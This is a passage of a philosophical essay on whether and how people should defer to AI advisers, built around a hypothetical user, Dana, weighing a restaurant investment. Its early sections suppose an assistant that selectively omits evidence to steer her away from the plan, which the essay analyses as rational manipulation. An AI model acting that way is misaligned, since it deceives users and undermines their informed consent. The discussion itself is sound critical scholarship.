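But she needs to know how many facts it has. If it had only the five it mentioned, her confidence should be 97%, but if it had fifteen and kept back ten favourable ones, her confidence should be 3%, even though she hears the same five sentences. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to reveal things like earnings forecasts. Ali and colleagues credit Dye with identifying one obstacle to unravelling, which is that outsiders can't be sure the silent party has anything to reveal. Dana is even less certain, because she has little idea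 what the assistant knows about restaurants.

Dana also needs to know which way the assistant is leaning. A car buyer knows the dealer wants to sell, so if he doesn't mention the service history, she can guess why. But Dana thinks her assistant is impartial, so she has no reason to take its silence about the restaurant's customers as a sign that they are loyal.

Ali and colleagues list other obstacles, including that disclosing information can have a cost and that listeners may be naive. They also show that unravelling can fail when the speaker never gains by revealing everything. For example, a shopper who proves exactly how much she would pay for something lets the seller charge her that amount. In a broad class of such cases, a speaker who decides what to reveal after learning the facts can do almost as well as one who, like the prosecutor, commits to a method in advance. So the prosecutor's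 legal duty to report every result is not always essential to this kind of influence.

### Leaving out a truth because it might mislead

In the ten-fact example, the assistant withholds good evidence. It would have a better excuse for withholding misleading evidence. Suppose the restaurant next door has just sold for a very high price. The assistant knows that the buyer wanted the building for flats, but it expects Dana to take the sale as a sign that the street is good for restaurants, even if it explains the buyer's reason. So it doesn't mention the sale.

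Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls this rational manipulation and defines it by five conditions:

1. The persuader aims to convince the listener of some claim.
2. The persuader believes that the claim is true and that reason supports it.
3. The persuader knows of something accurate that the listener might take as important evidence against the claim.
4. The persuader deliberately leaves it out, for fear that it would mislead the listener.
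5. The listener has no compelling reason to expect this.

Mentioning the sale in small print so that Dana will overlook it would also count. Putting stronger evidence first or framing the case around it would not. The changes in order and wording that Giannouris and colleagues found therefore fall outside this definition, though Breakey allows that framing can be wrong for other reasons.

He argues that rational manipulation wrongs the listener in three ways that concern her autonomy. First, it goes against her consent, because she would want to decide using everything she considers relevant, and the method works only if she doesn't know about it. Second, it fails to respect her as someone who can reason, because the persuader predicts that she will make a mistake and works around it instead of giving her the evidence and arguing about what it means. Third, it leaves her with a fragile belief.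 If Dana hears about the sale next month, she may change her mind again and stop trusting the assistant, and she will be no better at judging property news than before.

His remaining objection is that Dana has a right to run her own life. Having better judgment doesn't give anyone else the right to govern her thoughts, because each person's reason is there to direct their own life. If someone manipulates her beliefs, the choices she bases on them are less her own. Running her own life also includes deciding what to learn and from whom.

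Breakey also worries that a persuader who hides evidence for someone's benefit may be wrong about what is true, since people overestimate their own judgment. Someone who never sees the evidence can't correct the persuader's mistake. This worry would weaken if AI systems became more reliable than people, but the three objections from autonomy would not, since Breakey holds that even an infallible persuader could fail to respect someone's consent and reasoning.

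### Managing what people know for their own good

Some philosophers are more sympathetic to this kind of filtering. Epistemic paternalism means controlling what information people get, or how they inquire, to improve their beliefs. According to Breakey, Alvin Goldman applied the term in 1991 to cases in which those who control information substitute their own judgment for the audience's. Courts, for example, restrict what juries may hear about a defendant's past misconduct.

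Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, who defended epistemic paternalism in a 2013 book, argues that personal autonomy is no objection to it. He relies on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that paternalism doesn't interfere with autonomy when it concerns things everyone values only as means to an end. Jurors, for example, form beliefs about a case only as a means to reaching the right verdict.

Breakey replies that what matters is how the person herself values it. Jurors would probably agree to the rule, because they care above all about justice for the defendant. But many people also value making up their own minds. Dana might be glad to have someone else filter the statistics on restaurant closures, since she only wants to know the chance of losing her money, but she is less likely to want that kind of help in deciding how much to risk for a friend. The sale next door bears mostly on the money, so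 the objection from consent is stronger there than the objection from personal autonomy.

Stephen John argues that experts should sometimes keep the public from seeing how scientists really work. Laypeople have an idealised picture of science, he says, so learning the reality may lead them to doubt well-supported findings such as global warming. Breakey objects that this treats people's beliefs as things to adjust. He would have scientists listen to people's concerns and answer them, which is slower but leaves people better able to judge the next finding.

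Breakey also answers three general defences of rational manipulation:

- **People accept plenty of influence that isn't rational, such as jingles and perfume.** He replies that people can expect those influences and step back to think, whereas rational manipulation corrupts the thinking itself.
- **Listeners are responsible for their own beliefs and can look elsewhere.** Dana could, but she has no reason to think anything is missing. People can also check whether someone has lied to them, and that doesn't excuse the liar.
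- **True beliefs matter, and so do their consequences.** Breakey accepts that this might justify manipulation in rare, urgent emergencies. Dana has a lot of money at stake, but she can take another week to decide, so the assistant has time to explain the sale.

### When leaving things out is acceptable

Most of Breakey's exceptions depend on what the listener expects. A lawyer or a salesman is a known advocate, so nobody expects him to argue the other side. A scientist can leave out conspiracy theories, because people know what she was trained to discuss. Teachers can be selective with young children, because the children's autonomy needs less protection and they may later understand and endorse the choice. A persuader with little time can also stick to the points he thinks matter most.

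Some roles are ambiguous. A doctor recommending a treatment is an expert with a view, but she also needs the patient's informed consent. A friend who sells cars may think of himself as a salesman while the buyer thinks of him as a friend. Breakey says manipulation is possible in such cases because the two people understand the conversation differently. The role of Dana's assistant is similarly ambiguous. She may think it is giving her an impartial summary when it has already decided to talk her out of the plan.

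The AI could correct that impression by telling her, "I think this is a bad idea, and I've left out some things I think would mislead you." She would then have reason to expect omissions, so Breakey's fifth condition would no longer hold. She could ask the AI what they were, or ask her friend. If she did neither, the facts she had heard would still push her in the same direction.

### What would full disclosure mean for a system with thousands of facts?

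The assistant can't tell Dana everything. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI made about 37 checkable claims in a typical 14-minute conversation. At that rate, stating 3,000 relevant facts would take about 19 hours, and the important ones would be as hard to find as terms in small print.

Breakey's standard is more modest. A persuader should share what he knows and expects the listener to find relevant, but he has no duty to search his memory for more. That limit makes sense for people, who can't recall everything they know, but less clearly for an assistant that can search a large body of information in seconds. The better the assistant understands Dana, the more it can predict what she would want to know, so its advantages over her seem to increase how much it should tell her. It also can't use limited time as an excuse for long, because Dana can come back to it, and Breakey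 says the excuse runs out in long or repeated conversations.

The assistant could instead give Dana a fair summary, a selection of facts that leaves her with the same belief as all the facts would. In the ten-fact example, one fact from each side would do, because she would stay at 50%. Choosing facts for a particular listener can also help her. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) models companies and campaigns that use personal data to decide what to tell people, and shows how both the senders and the recipients can benefit. But to summarize 3,000 facts fairly, the assistant has to judge how much each one matters and which ones overlap, and Dana can't check those judgments without the knowledge she lacks.

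The assistant could also describe what it has left out, including roughly how many other facts it knows, which side they favor overall, and the best case for the restaurant. This would give Dana some of what a wary listener needs to interpret silence, and remove the secrecy Breakey objects to. She would still have to trust the description, so its value to her depends on whether she has good reason to believe the assistant.

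## When is it rational to believe an adviser that is usually right?

Dana can't check most of what the assistant tells her about restaurants, but she can have evidence of how reliable the assistant is. If its forecasts have usually come true, she has a reason to believe the next one, even when she can't follow the reasoning. Philosophers disagree about how she should then treat the opinion she already had.

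### From obeying an authority to believing one

An epistemic authority for Dana is a source that is much better placed than she is to know the truth in some domain, and that she recognises as such. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, stresses that whether a source is an authority depends on who is asking, about what and when. A grandmother can be an authority for her grandchild on how fish breathe without being an expert. The gap in reliability has to be fairly wide, so we wouldn't normally call someone who is right 80% of the time an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time.

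The best-known account of how to treat an authority is Joseph Raz's normal justification thesis, which comes from political philosophy. On this account, roughly, a person should follow another's instructions when she is more likely to act on the reasons that already apply to her by following them than by weighing those reasons herself. For example, someone leaving a burning building wants to avoid the smoke and find a clear staircase. A fire officer knows more about both, so she will probably do best by going where he points. If she only weighed his instruction against her own guess about the smoke, she would lose much of the benefit of his knowledge.

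Linda Zagzebski extended this idea from action to belief in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), which gives two conditions, either of which justifies taking someone as an authority. One is that you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out yourself. The other is that a belief you take from them is more likely to survive your own later reflection. In either case, she says, you should let the authority's belief replace your own reasons on the question. This preemption doesn't require Dana to forget why she thought the restaurant would do well, only to stop basing her belief on those reasons.

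The main alternative is the total evidence view, under which the authority's verdict is one weighty reason that Dana should combine with her own.

### The track record in numbers

The chief argument for preemption is about track records. Suppose the assistant is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions about small businesses, such as whether a restaurant will still be open in three years, and Dana is right 70% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that she is no more likely to be wrong on the questions it gets wrong than on any others. Out of 1,000 questions, the results would be:

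| | Dana right | Dana wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 665 | 285 |
| Assistant wrong | 35 | 15 |

They disagree on 320 questions, and the assistant is right on 285, or about 89%. If Dana always defers, she is right 95% of the time. If she overrules the assistant in half of their disagreements, chosen at random, she is right on the 665 questions where they correctly agree and on 160 of the 320 where they disagree. That comes to 82.5%, which is better than she would do alone but 12.5 points worse than if she always deferred. In a passage that Jäger quotes, Raz says that when he adopts the authority's judgment, "my rate of mistakes declines and equals that of the authority".

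On 35 questions, though, Dana was right and let the assistant talk her out of her answer. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey suggests avoiding some of these losses by following the authority except when you know, or are sure, that it is wrong. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, replies that a layperson is rarely in a position to know this, and that people are often sure of things because they know too little about the subject. In the figures above, Dana is right in only 11% of her disagreements with the assistant. Overruling it whenever she feels sure will help only if she is right more than half the time when she does.

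### Changing the assumptions

The result depends on three assumptions that may not hold for Dana's restaurant.

She may have evidence that the assistant lacks. Suppose it predicts that the restaurant will close and, based on its record, she puts the odds of closure at 19 to 1. But she hasn't told it that the landlord agreed yesterday to halve the rent. If that news is four times as likely for a restaurant that will survive as for one that will close, the odds of closure drop to 19 to 4, a probability of about 83%. She should be less confident but still expect the restaurant to close. She should expect it to survive only if the news is more than 19 times as likely for a restaurant that will survive as for one that will close.

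Dana's and the assistant's errors may be correlated. Suppose both have read the same flawed trade survey, and Dana is wrong on every question the assistant gets wrong. Then the assistant is right whenever they disagree, so she has even more reason to defer to it. But their agreement is weaker evidence, because a shared answer is now right only 93% of the time, compared with 98% when their errors were independent.

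At the opposite extreme, suppose Dana is right on every question the assistant gets wrong. They now disagree on 350 questions out of 1,000, and the assistant is right on 300 of them, or 86%. So she should still defer to it when they disagree, unless she has some way of recognising the questions it gets wrong.

The assistant's 95% accuracy may also come from another domain, such as exam questions on company law. If it were right only 60% of the time about restaurants in small towns, Dana would be right in 61% of their disagreements and should keep her own view. If she didn't know which figure applied and thought 95% and 60% equally likely, deferring would give her an expected accuracy of 77.5%, still better than her own 70%.

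Even within one domain, an average can hide low accuracy on hard cases. An assistant that gets 99% of ordinary questions right and 59% of unusual ones will average 95% if one question in ten is unusual. A question about a restaurant run by an old friend, on a lease with odd terms, might well be one of the unusual ones.

### Should Dana's own reasons still count?

The track-record argument helps Dana decide which answer to accept, but it gives less guidance on how confident to be. Under preemption, she lets the assistant's verdict replace her own reasons, so she is 95% confident in it whether or not she had already reached the same answer. If their errors are independent, that is a mistake, because the assistant is right 98% of the time when she agrees with it and 89% when she doesn't. Under the total evidence view, she would nearly always give the same answers, but with more accurate confidence.

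Jäger describes a similar argument from Katherine Dormandy. If an authority believes something and you have an independent reason to believe it too, the two together support the belief better than the authority's word alone. Defenders of preemption reply that the authority has probably considered your reason already, so you would be counting it twice. Jäger doubts this. Even if the authority relied on the same reason, he says, you learn something new when you find out that someone so well placed found it convincing.

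How confident Dana should be therefore depends heavily on whether the assistant has taken account of her reasons. If it has already weighed them all correctly, her opinion adds no information, and she should be 95% confident in the assistant's answer whether or not her opinion matches it.

Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann build this into their version of preemption, which Hexsel defends in a narrower form. They hold that a layperson should set aside her own evidence within the authority's domain unless she has reason to believe that the authority ignored it. By their argument, Dana has reason to think the assistant is better than she is at both gathering and weighing evidence. If she gives her own evidence any further weight, she will move away from the assistant's estimate, which she has reason to think is more accurate than hers.

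That argument works if she can assume the assistant has seen the evidence. Jäger tells a story about the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, told him 5,500 feet was enough and named a different route. When Bocheński asked why, the instructor climbed into his plane without answering, and Bocheński followed him. That was probably sensible, but he couldn't know whether the instructor had thought about his reasons or just done what he always did.

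Preemption also looks odd when a layperson can easily check the answer for herself. In Constantin and Grundmann's example, an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but a layperson looks up on a clear night and can't see it. Constantin and Grundmann accept that she needn't defer, but say this is because the question has left the astronomer's domain. Jäger objects that the question would then also have left that domain if she had seen the comet, so the astronomer would lose authority over it even though the prediction was right.

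### Can an AI be an authority at all?

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that AI systems, however accurate their predictions, lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires. They say that a person who properly uses an AI can form a "hybrid" agent with it that can be both an expert and an authority. They deny AI authority less completely than expertise, since AI can hold "weak authority" in certain contexts, according to the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication* notice about the paper.

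Rico Hauswald takes the opposite side. *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi 2025) describes the problem he starts from. On the usual view, an authority knows or understands more than a novice, and knowing requires beliefs, which language models may not have. Yet people relate to language models much as they relate to human authorities. One could respond by denying that the models are authorities, granting that they have beliefs, or changing the definition of an authority, as Hauswald does. For him, deferring to an AI means treating its outputs as strong enough signs of the truth to believe what they suggest. The outputs deserve this treatment if they are reliably connected to the truth.

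Mizrahi offers two arguments against Hauswald. One is that language models are "bullshit machines", which produce text without regard for whether it is true, so their outputs can't reliably indicate what is true. The other is that a model can't take responsibility for what it says or be held to account.

The argument about bullshit fails against an adviser that really is right 95% of the time, because a system could give reliable answers without caring about the truth, as a thermometer does. The argument works better as a reason to doubt untested claims of high accuracy. The argument about responsibility may affect whether Dana should respect the assistant or feel betrayed by it, but an adviser can have an excellent record even if nobody can blame it.

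Whether the assistant understands the law is harder to set aside, because it may affect which questions its record is a good guide to. If the assistant gets ordinary leases right by recognising familiar wording, it might fail on an unusual lease that a solicitor who understood the law could handle. Dana would then have reason to trust it on a narrower range of questions, but not to ignore its record.

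Zagzebski herself may tie authority less closely to humans than this debate suggests. According to a review of her book *Epistemic Authority*, she allows that an object or even a strategy can be an authority. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, likewise argue that AI doesn't have to be an expert to be a source of authority, and that a system might be both an expert and a scientific instrument. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, thinks revising definitions does little to settle such questions. He proposes treating an AI as if it were a human informant where the comparison is useful, without claiming that it is one. His approach seems to be enough for deciding what Dana should believe about the restaurant.

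### Lange's case against deferring completely

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems could be authorities and asks how users should respond to them. One answer, which he calls AI preemptionism, is that the output of a recognised AI authority should replace the user's own reasons. He finds this view tempting because some systems are very accurate in narrow domains and don't get tired, but he thinks AI makes three familiar objections to preemption more serious.

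The first is uncritical deference. AI systems can miss things, just as human authorities can, but a system with an impressive record and hidden reasoning may seem infallible. Its users may assume that it has already considered whatever they know. Dana might not mention the new rent because she thinks the assistant must have allowed for something like it.

Another is entrenchment. Lackey points out that someone brought up among extremists will choose extremists as authorities, and that preemption then gives her no way out. Jäger replies that extremists aren't authorities if an authority must actually be better placed, though he grants that this is of little practical help to someone who has picked the wrong ones. Lange thinks AI makes escape harder because automated systems can also control what else people see. He adds that they show none of the usual signs of failure, such as hesitation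 or self-doubt. This is truer of a program that returns only a score than of Dana's assistant, which can tell her it is unsure. But that may not help her much, since people in the persuasion experiments mostly failed to notice inaccurate claims even in conversation.

Lange's remaining objection is that users lose their own reasons for what they believe. A doctor who accepts an AI's diagnosis may not know which features of the scan led to it. If she also drops her own reasoning, she has a conclusion but doesn't understand why it might be true. An assistant that explains itself gives Dana new reasons to replace her old ones, but she may not be able to judge them.

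Lange's alternative is a total evidence view in which the AI's output adds to the user's reasons. Users should generally defer to an AI authority, but withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

1. **Domain mismatch.** The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the AI.
2. **Undermined reliability.** There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. **Conflicting authority.** A human or AI authority of similar reliability disagrees.
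4. **Novel evidence.** The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

In his formulation, the user defers unless one of the four exceptions applies. He thinks few current systems qualify as authorities, because a system needs to be accurate and have continuing checks on its reliability, and its users need a way to tell when an exception applies. In his view, medical imaging systems come close if they have a well-defined task and have been through rigorous clinical testing.

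### Could Dana tell when not to defer?

It is hard to tell whether a general-purpose assistant's track record applies to a particular question. The makers of an imaging system might state that they tested it on chest X-rays of adults. Dana's question combines lease law, local trade and her friend's character, and nobody may have measured the assistant's accuracy on that combination. She can see that a question about her friend is unlike a question about tax, but she can't easily tell whether his restaurant is like the ones the assistant has judged correctly before.

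Recurring errors are hard to spot for a different reason: she won't learn whether a three-year forecast was right until three years later. Suppose the assistant's accuracy has fallen from 95% to 80%, and she checks ten forecasts whose outcomes she knows. She still has a 38% chance of finding at most one mistake, as she usually would if its accuracy were still 95%. She would do better to rely on records that other people have kept over thousands of cases. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge.

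Dana can notice a conflict more easily, since she can ask her accountant. But she can't easily tell whether the accountant is about as reliable as the assistant on this question. The philosopher Alvin Goldman has suggested ways for a novice to choose between experts, but these methods also require evidence about the experts, such as their past success.

So when the gap is large, Dana will often fail to notice that an exception applies, and will defer. This makes Lange's view hard to distinguish from preemption in practice. The two views are also close in theory, because a defender of preemption can accept all four exceptions. Constantin and Grundmann already exempt evidence that the authority ignored, and they limit the authority to its own domain. Grundmann also lets laypeople reject a supposed authority because other authorities disagree or because it has made a logical mistake. Zagzebski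 says that if your doctor tells you to take 4,000 pills a day, you should stop treating her as an authority.

What still separates the two views is how confident Dana should be when none of the exceptions applies. That difference shrinks as the assistant improves. If she stays at 70% and their errors remain independent, the figures are:

| Assistant's accuracy | Assistant right when they disagree | Assistant right when they agree |
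|---|---|---|
| 80% | 63% | 90% |
| 95% | 89% | 98% |
| 99% | 97.7% | 99.6% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

Her own opinion should greatly affect how confident she is if the assistant is right 80% of the time, but barely affect it if the assistant is right 99.9% of the time. On questions where the gap between them is that large, the total evidence view, which counts her opinion, gives nearly the same result as preemption, which sets it aside.

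The novel evidence exception holds up better than the others, because Dana doesn't need to understand restaurants to know what she has and hasn't told the assistant. The more general knowledge the assistant has, the less likely she is to have thought of a general point it missed, such as that seaside restaurants do well in summer. But it couldn't work out from general knowledge that her landlord halved the rent yesterday. Lange suggests that a user with such evidence can either weigh it against the AI's conclusion herself or give it to the AI and ask for a new assessment. If the assistant is much better than Dana at weighing evidence, she should usually tell it about the rent. Once it has taken the rent into account, the exception no longer applies, and she should defer to it again.

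## Can a person defer to an AI and still run her own life?

If the assistant is usually right about restaurants, Dana will make fewer mistakes by accepting its forecasts than by relying on her own. But someone who let another person run her whole life might make fewer mistakes too. So the accuracy of the forecasts doesn't settle whether Dana is still in charge when she defers.

### Choosing an adviser as self-government

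Suppose Dana has compared the assistant's past forecasts with what happened. She has decided to rely on it for questions about trade and leases, and would stop if her accountant found a serious mistake. She has assessed the adviser but not the case against the restaurant. Choosing whom to trust, for reasons she could defend, is arguably one way a person governs herself.

Both accounts of autonomy can accept this. If autonomy means acting on motives that you endorse on reflection, Dana qualifies because she endorses her policy of following the assistant on these questions. If it means responding to reasons that you can assess, she also qualifies, though her reasons are about the assistant rather than the restaurant. She would have ignored the forecast if the assistant's record had been poor. So step 3 of the argument against the common view is not enough to establish step 4, because a person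 can change her mind out of trust and still be in control, as long as she controls whom she trusts.

That condition rules out much ordinary deference. Suppose Dana instead used the same assistant because it came with her phone, and couldn't say what would make her stop. She would get the same forecasts, but she would never have made the judgment about the adviser that was supposed to make the resulting beliefs her own. Most users are probably somewhere between these two cases.

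*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use Anthropic's assistant Claude, also holds that people can defer without losing control. It calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Neither deferring nor losing a skill counts by itself. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered. This definition is based on outcomes, so in one way it is less demanding than the view above. The Dana who never wondered why she trusted her assistant would count as empowered for as long as it led her to true beliefs and choices that fit her values.

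### Believing something without understanding why

If Dana believes that the restaurant will fail but doesn't understand why, she may be unable to adapt her decision or defend it. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) treats understanding why something is true as a set of abilities. Hills is writing about morality, but the same abilities easily apply to decisions like Dana's.

Suppose the restaurant will fail because its winter takings won't cover the rent. If Dana understands that, she can follow someone's explanation of it and explain it in her own words. She could also conclude that the restaurant will probably fail if she were told only about the takings, and work out the reason if she were told only that it will fail. She could do both for a similar business, such as a beach café. Hills thinks people acquire these abilities through practice, much as they learn to swim, so an adviser usually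 can't pass them on just by stating the answer.

If Dana has only the answer, she won't know how to respond when her friend phones to say he has found a smaller site. She will also have little to tell him when he asks why she pulled out. "The assistant expects you to fail, and it's usually right" may be a good reason for her to believe he will fail, but he learns nothing from it about his restaurant. In *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, Knutzen calls such reasons second-best when people justify their moral decisions to one another, because they concern the source of a claim rather than what makes it true.

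Dana can ask the assistant again about the smaller site, but that means deferring again. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) grants that taking someone's word gives you at most knowledge, not understanding, but denies that you would understand more by ignoring a reliable source. If Dana ignored the forecast, she would know no more about restaurants and be more likely to lose her money. She can defer and also ask the assistant to explain its forecast, then test herself on the beach café.

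How much her lack of understanding matters depends on what she has to do next. If she were managing the restaurant, she would need to understand the business because she would face new decisions every day, but an investor who decides once needs to understand much less. People hold many factual beliefs on someone else's word. Knutzen sees nothing wrong with still believing what a friend told you twenty years ago about the range of arctic foxes, but argues that beliefs about right and wrong are different.

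### What is a friendship worth?

The assistant can estimate the chance that the restaurant will fail, but Dana also has to decide how much she is prepared to lose for a friend. Suppose her £60,000 would become £90,000 if the restaurant survived and nothing if it failed. With a 50% chance of failure, she would get back £45,000 on average, so backing her friend would cost her £15,000. With an 80% chance, she would get back £18,000 on average, at a cost of £42,000.

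If she accepts the forecast, she learns how much money she would lose on average by helping him. Whether helping him is worth that much depends on her values, and so does how much worse it would be to lose her savings than to add to them. An assistant that just tells her the investment is "unwise" has made both of these value judgments for her, as well as the forecast.

Philosophers have discussed deference about values mainly in the case of morality. In Hills's example, you wonder whether it is acceptable to eat meat. Nobody objects if you take a friend's word that animals can suffer, but it seems odd to take her word that eating them is wrong without considering any reasons yourself. In *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009), Sarah McGrath treats this oddity as a "datum".

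Hills explains it by the value of acting for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but his action lacks the moral worth it would have if he understood why it was right. Virtuous people therefore tend to make moral judgments from their own understanding, though they are happy to take advice and talk problems through. Hills accepts that some people should defer, including children and adults whose judgment is badly biased.

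Paulina Sliwa replies that the examples look odd for other reasons. The person may not know something very basic, such as that it is wrong to kill innocent people, or may be trying to avoid responsibility. Or the question may be so controversial that nobody is a reliable source. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa also argues that Hills's list of abilities is too narrow, partly because it can't account for what people learn about morality from their own experience. That criticism may be a reason to favour Dana's own judgment, since she has experienced this friendship and the assistant hasn't.

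Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, goes further and defends deferring whenever it lowers the risk of doing wrong. In his main example, as Knutzen recounts it, Enoch gets caught up in nationalist feeling when Israel goes to war, and takes weeks to reach the sober view that his colleague Alon held from the start. Enoch concludes that in the next conflict he should adopt Alon's view straight away, especially if he has to vote.

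The assistant could play Alon's role for Dana. It may have months of her conversations to draw on, and it may often have told her things that she concluded for herself weeks later. If it now predicts that she will regret letting her friend down, she has some reason to believe it.

Knutzen agrees that people should sometimes defer about morality, but thinks there is a standing presumption against it. People owe one another explanations of what they do, and they should be able to see the point of rules that bind them. A society is more likely to correct bad moral rules if many people think about them independently, and people reason better about morality if they practise. These are stronger reasons against keeping a belief on someone's word for years than against first adopting it that way.

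The presumption no longer holds when the stakes are high and someone has to act before she can think it through. The stakes are high for Dana, but she can take another week. She could use that time to ask herself why she would regret refusing, and whether she would regret it because of the friend or just because of an awkward conversation.

Her question is only partly moral, because it concerns what she cares about as well as what she owes her friend. Knutzen suggests the presumption also covers personal questions, such as whom to marry or whether to have chemotherapy. Sharma and colleagues likewise say that people have to discover their values for themselves, so an AI that substitutes its own values may disempower them even if it means well.

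In *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, Davia and Palmira argue instead that moral deference looks suspicious because it resembles deferring to someone no better placed to judge than you are. If so, the suspicion should disappear for an AI that really knew more about morality than its users.

It is hard to establish that an AI has better moral judgment than the person it advises. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which people rated models' moral advice as good as that of professional ethicists, or better. But it also cites evidence that models adapt their moral justifications to the identity they perceive in the user, and people may rate advice highly when it resembles what they already think. Dana also knows more about this particular friendship than the assistant does, since it knows her friend only through what she has told it.

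She can still get help with the evaluative part. Knutzen borrows Eric Wiland's distinction between deferring about which considerations matter and deferring about how much weight to give them. The assistant might point out to Dana that her friend could feel guilty for years if he lost her savings. She can see at once why that matters, and then decide how much it should count. People seem to pay some attention to the reasons an AI gives. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which they seldom adopted moral advice the AI had justified badly.

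### When deference becomes a habit

Many reasonable acts of deference can add up to a life that Dana no longer directs. Suppose she takes 200 decisions to the assistant over ten years, and 20 of them are so close that a little extra weight on security would settle them. If the assistant gives security slightly more weight than she does, she will make the safe choice in all 20. None of those choices will be much of a mistake by her own standards, but she will have turned down the restaurant, a move to the coast and a late change of career, and she might have chosen some of those on her own.

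The Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude*, an essay about people who let a chatbot run their lives, argues that even perfect results would leave a person undeveloped if she hadn't done the choosing herself. Taken strictly, that would count against following a doctor's advice, but it is more convincing for decisions that shape a life. Knutzen compares moral judgment to raising children, which someone else might do better, though that isn't a decisive reason to hand the children over.

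Dana could review her deference as a whole, perhaps once a year, and take back the decisions she cares about most. To do that, she must be able and inclined to question what she has come to believe. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, argues that AI can weaken "epistemic agency", a person's control over forming and revising her beliefs, without taking away anyone's freedom.

Coeckelbergh's example is Claire, who grew up among white supremacists and wants to give up their beliefs. Nothing stops her, but personalised feeds and misleading statistics repeatedly present those beliefs as the default, so she keeps them unless she makes an effort to change. He compares this with a nudge, such as a supermarket display that steers shoppers without removing any options.

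He is mainly concerned with social media, and Dana's assistant is honest. But she can get its opinion in seconds, while forming her own might take a weekend, so over time she may stop trying. An assistant can also make it easier to revise a belief, however. Dana could ask it for the best case against its last piece of advice, the kind of argument Claire's feed would never have shown her.

### Evidence of lost skill

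If relying on AI also weakens people's skills, Dana could become less able to do such a review. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a literature review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly tested whether doctors perform worse without AI after getting used to it. In that study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues looked at 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to help detect growths during colonoscopies.

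The researchers compared only colonoscopies that the doctors performed without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 earlier procedures and 22.4% of 648 later ones, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season might explain some of the drop.

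Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
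|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results were significantly different after using AI than before, though some of the less experienced doctors performed too few procedures in the last phase to rule out a modest change. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients, so any loss of skill may fade once people stop using AI. Dana has no plans to stop, so her situation is more like that of the Polish doctors.

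Dana never knew how to assess a commercial lease, so she can't lose that skill. But she needs the ability to notice when a question is beyond an adviser's competence, and experiments on people's confidence are more relevant to that. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who saw an AI's advice became less willing to admit they didn't know the answer, even though the advice was nearly always wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. Nobody has tested whether the same happens when the advice is usually right.

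*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and what they learned. The paper contrasts two ways of relying on a machine. In what the researchers Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender", a person adopts an AI's answer as her own with hardly any scrutiny. In offloading, she hands over a narrow task, such as arithmetic, but stays in charge of solving the problem. Dana would be offloading if she had the assistant calculate the restaurant's cash flow under assumptions she had chosen. She would be closer to surrender if she asked only whether to invest.

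### Handing over judgment in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that users were ceding their judgment to Claude in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. An AI model rated each relevant conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common severe rating, for potential to distort beliefs, went to 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% for software development.

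In the conversations with at least moderate potential for distorted value judgments, users nearly always asked for the verdict themselves, with questions like "am I wrong", and rarely pushed back. Other users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, and some later returned and expressed regret, with statements like "it wasn't me". Such signs that users had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of all conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with at least moderate potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

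These figures show how often people ask an AI to judge for them, and on which subjects. They are weaker evidence about autonomy, because two people can type "tell me what to do" for different reasons. One may have tested the assistant's advice for months, while the other can't face deciding. A single conversation rarely shows which reason applies, or whether the user would have noticed bad advice.

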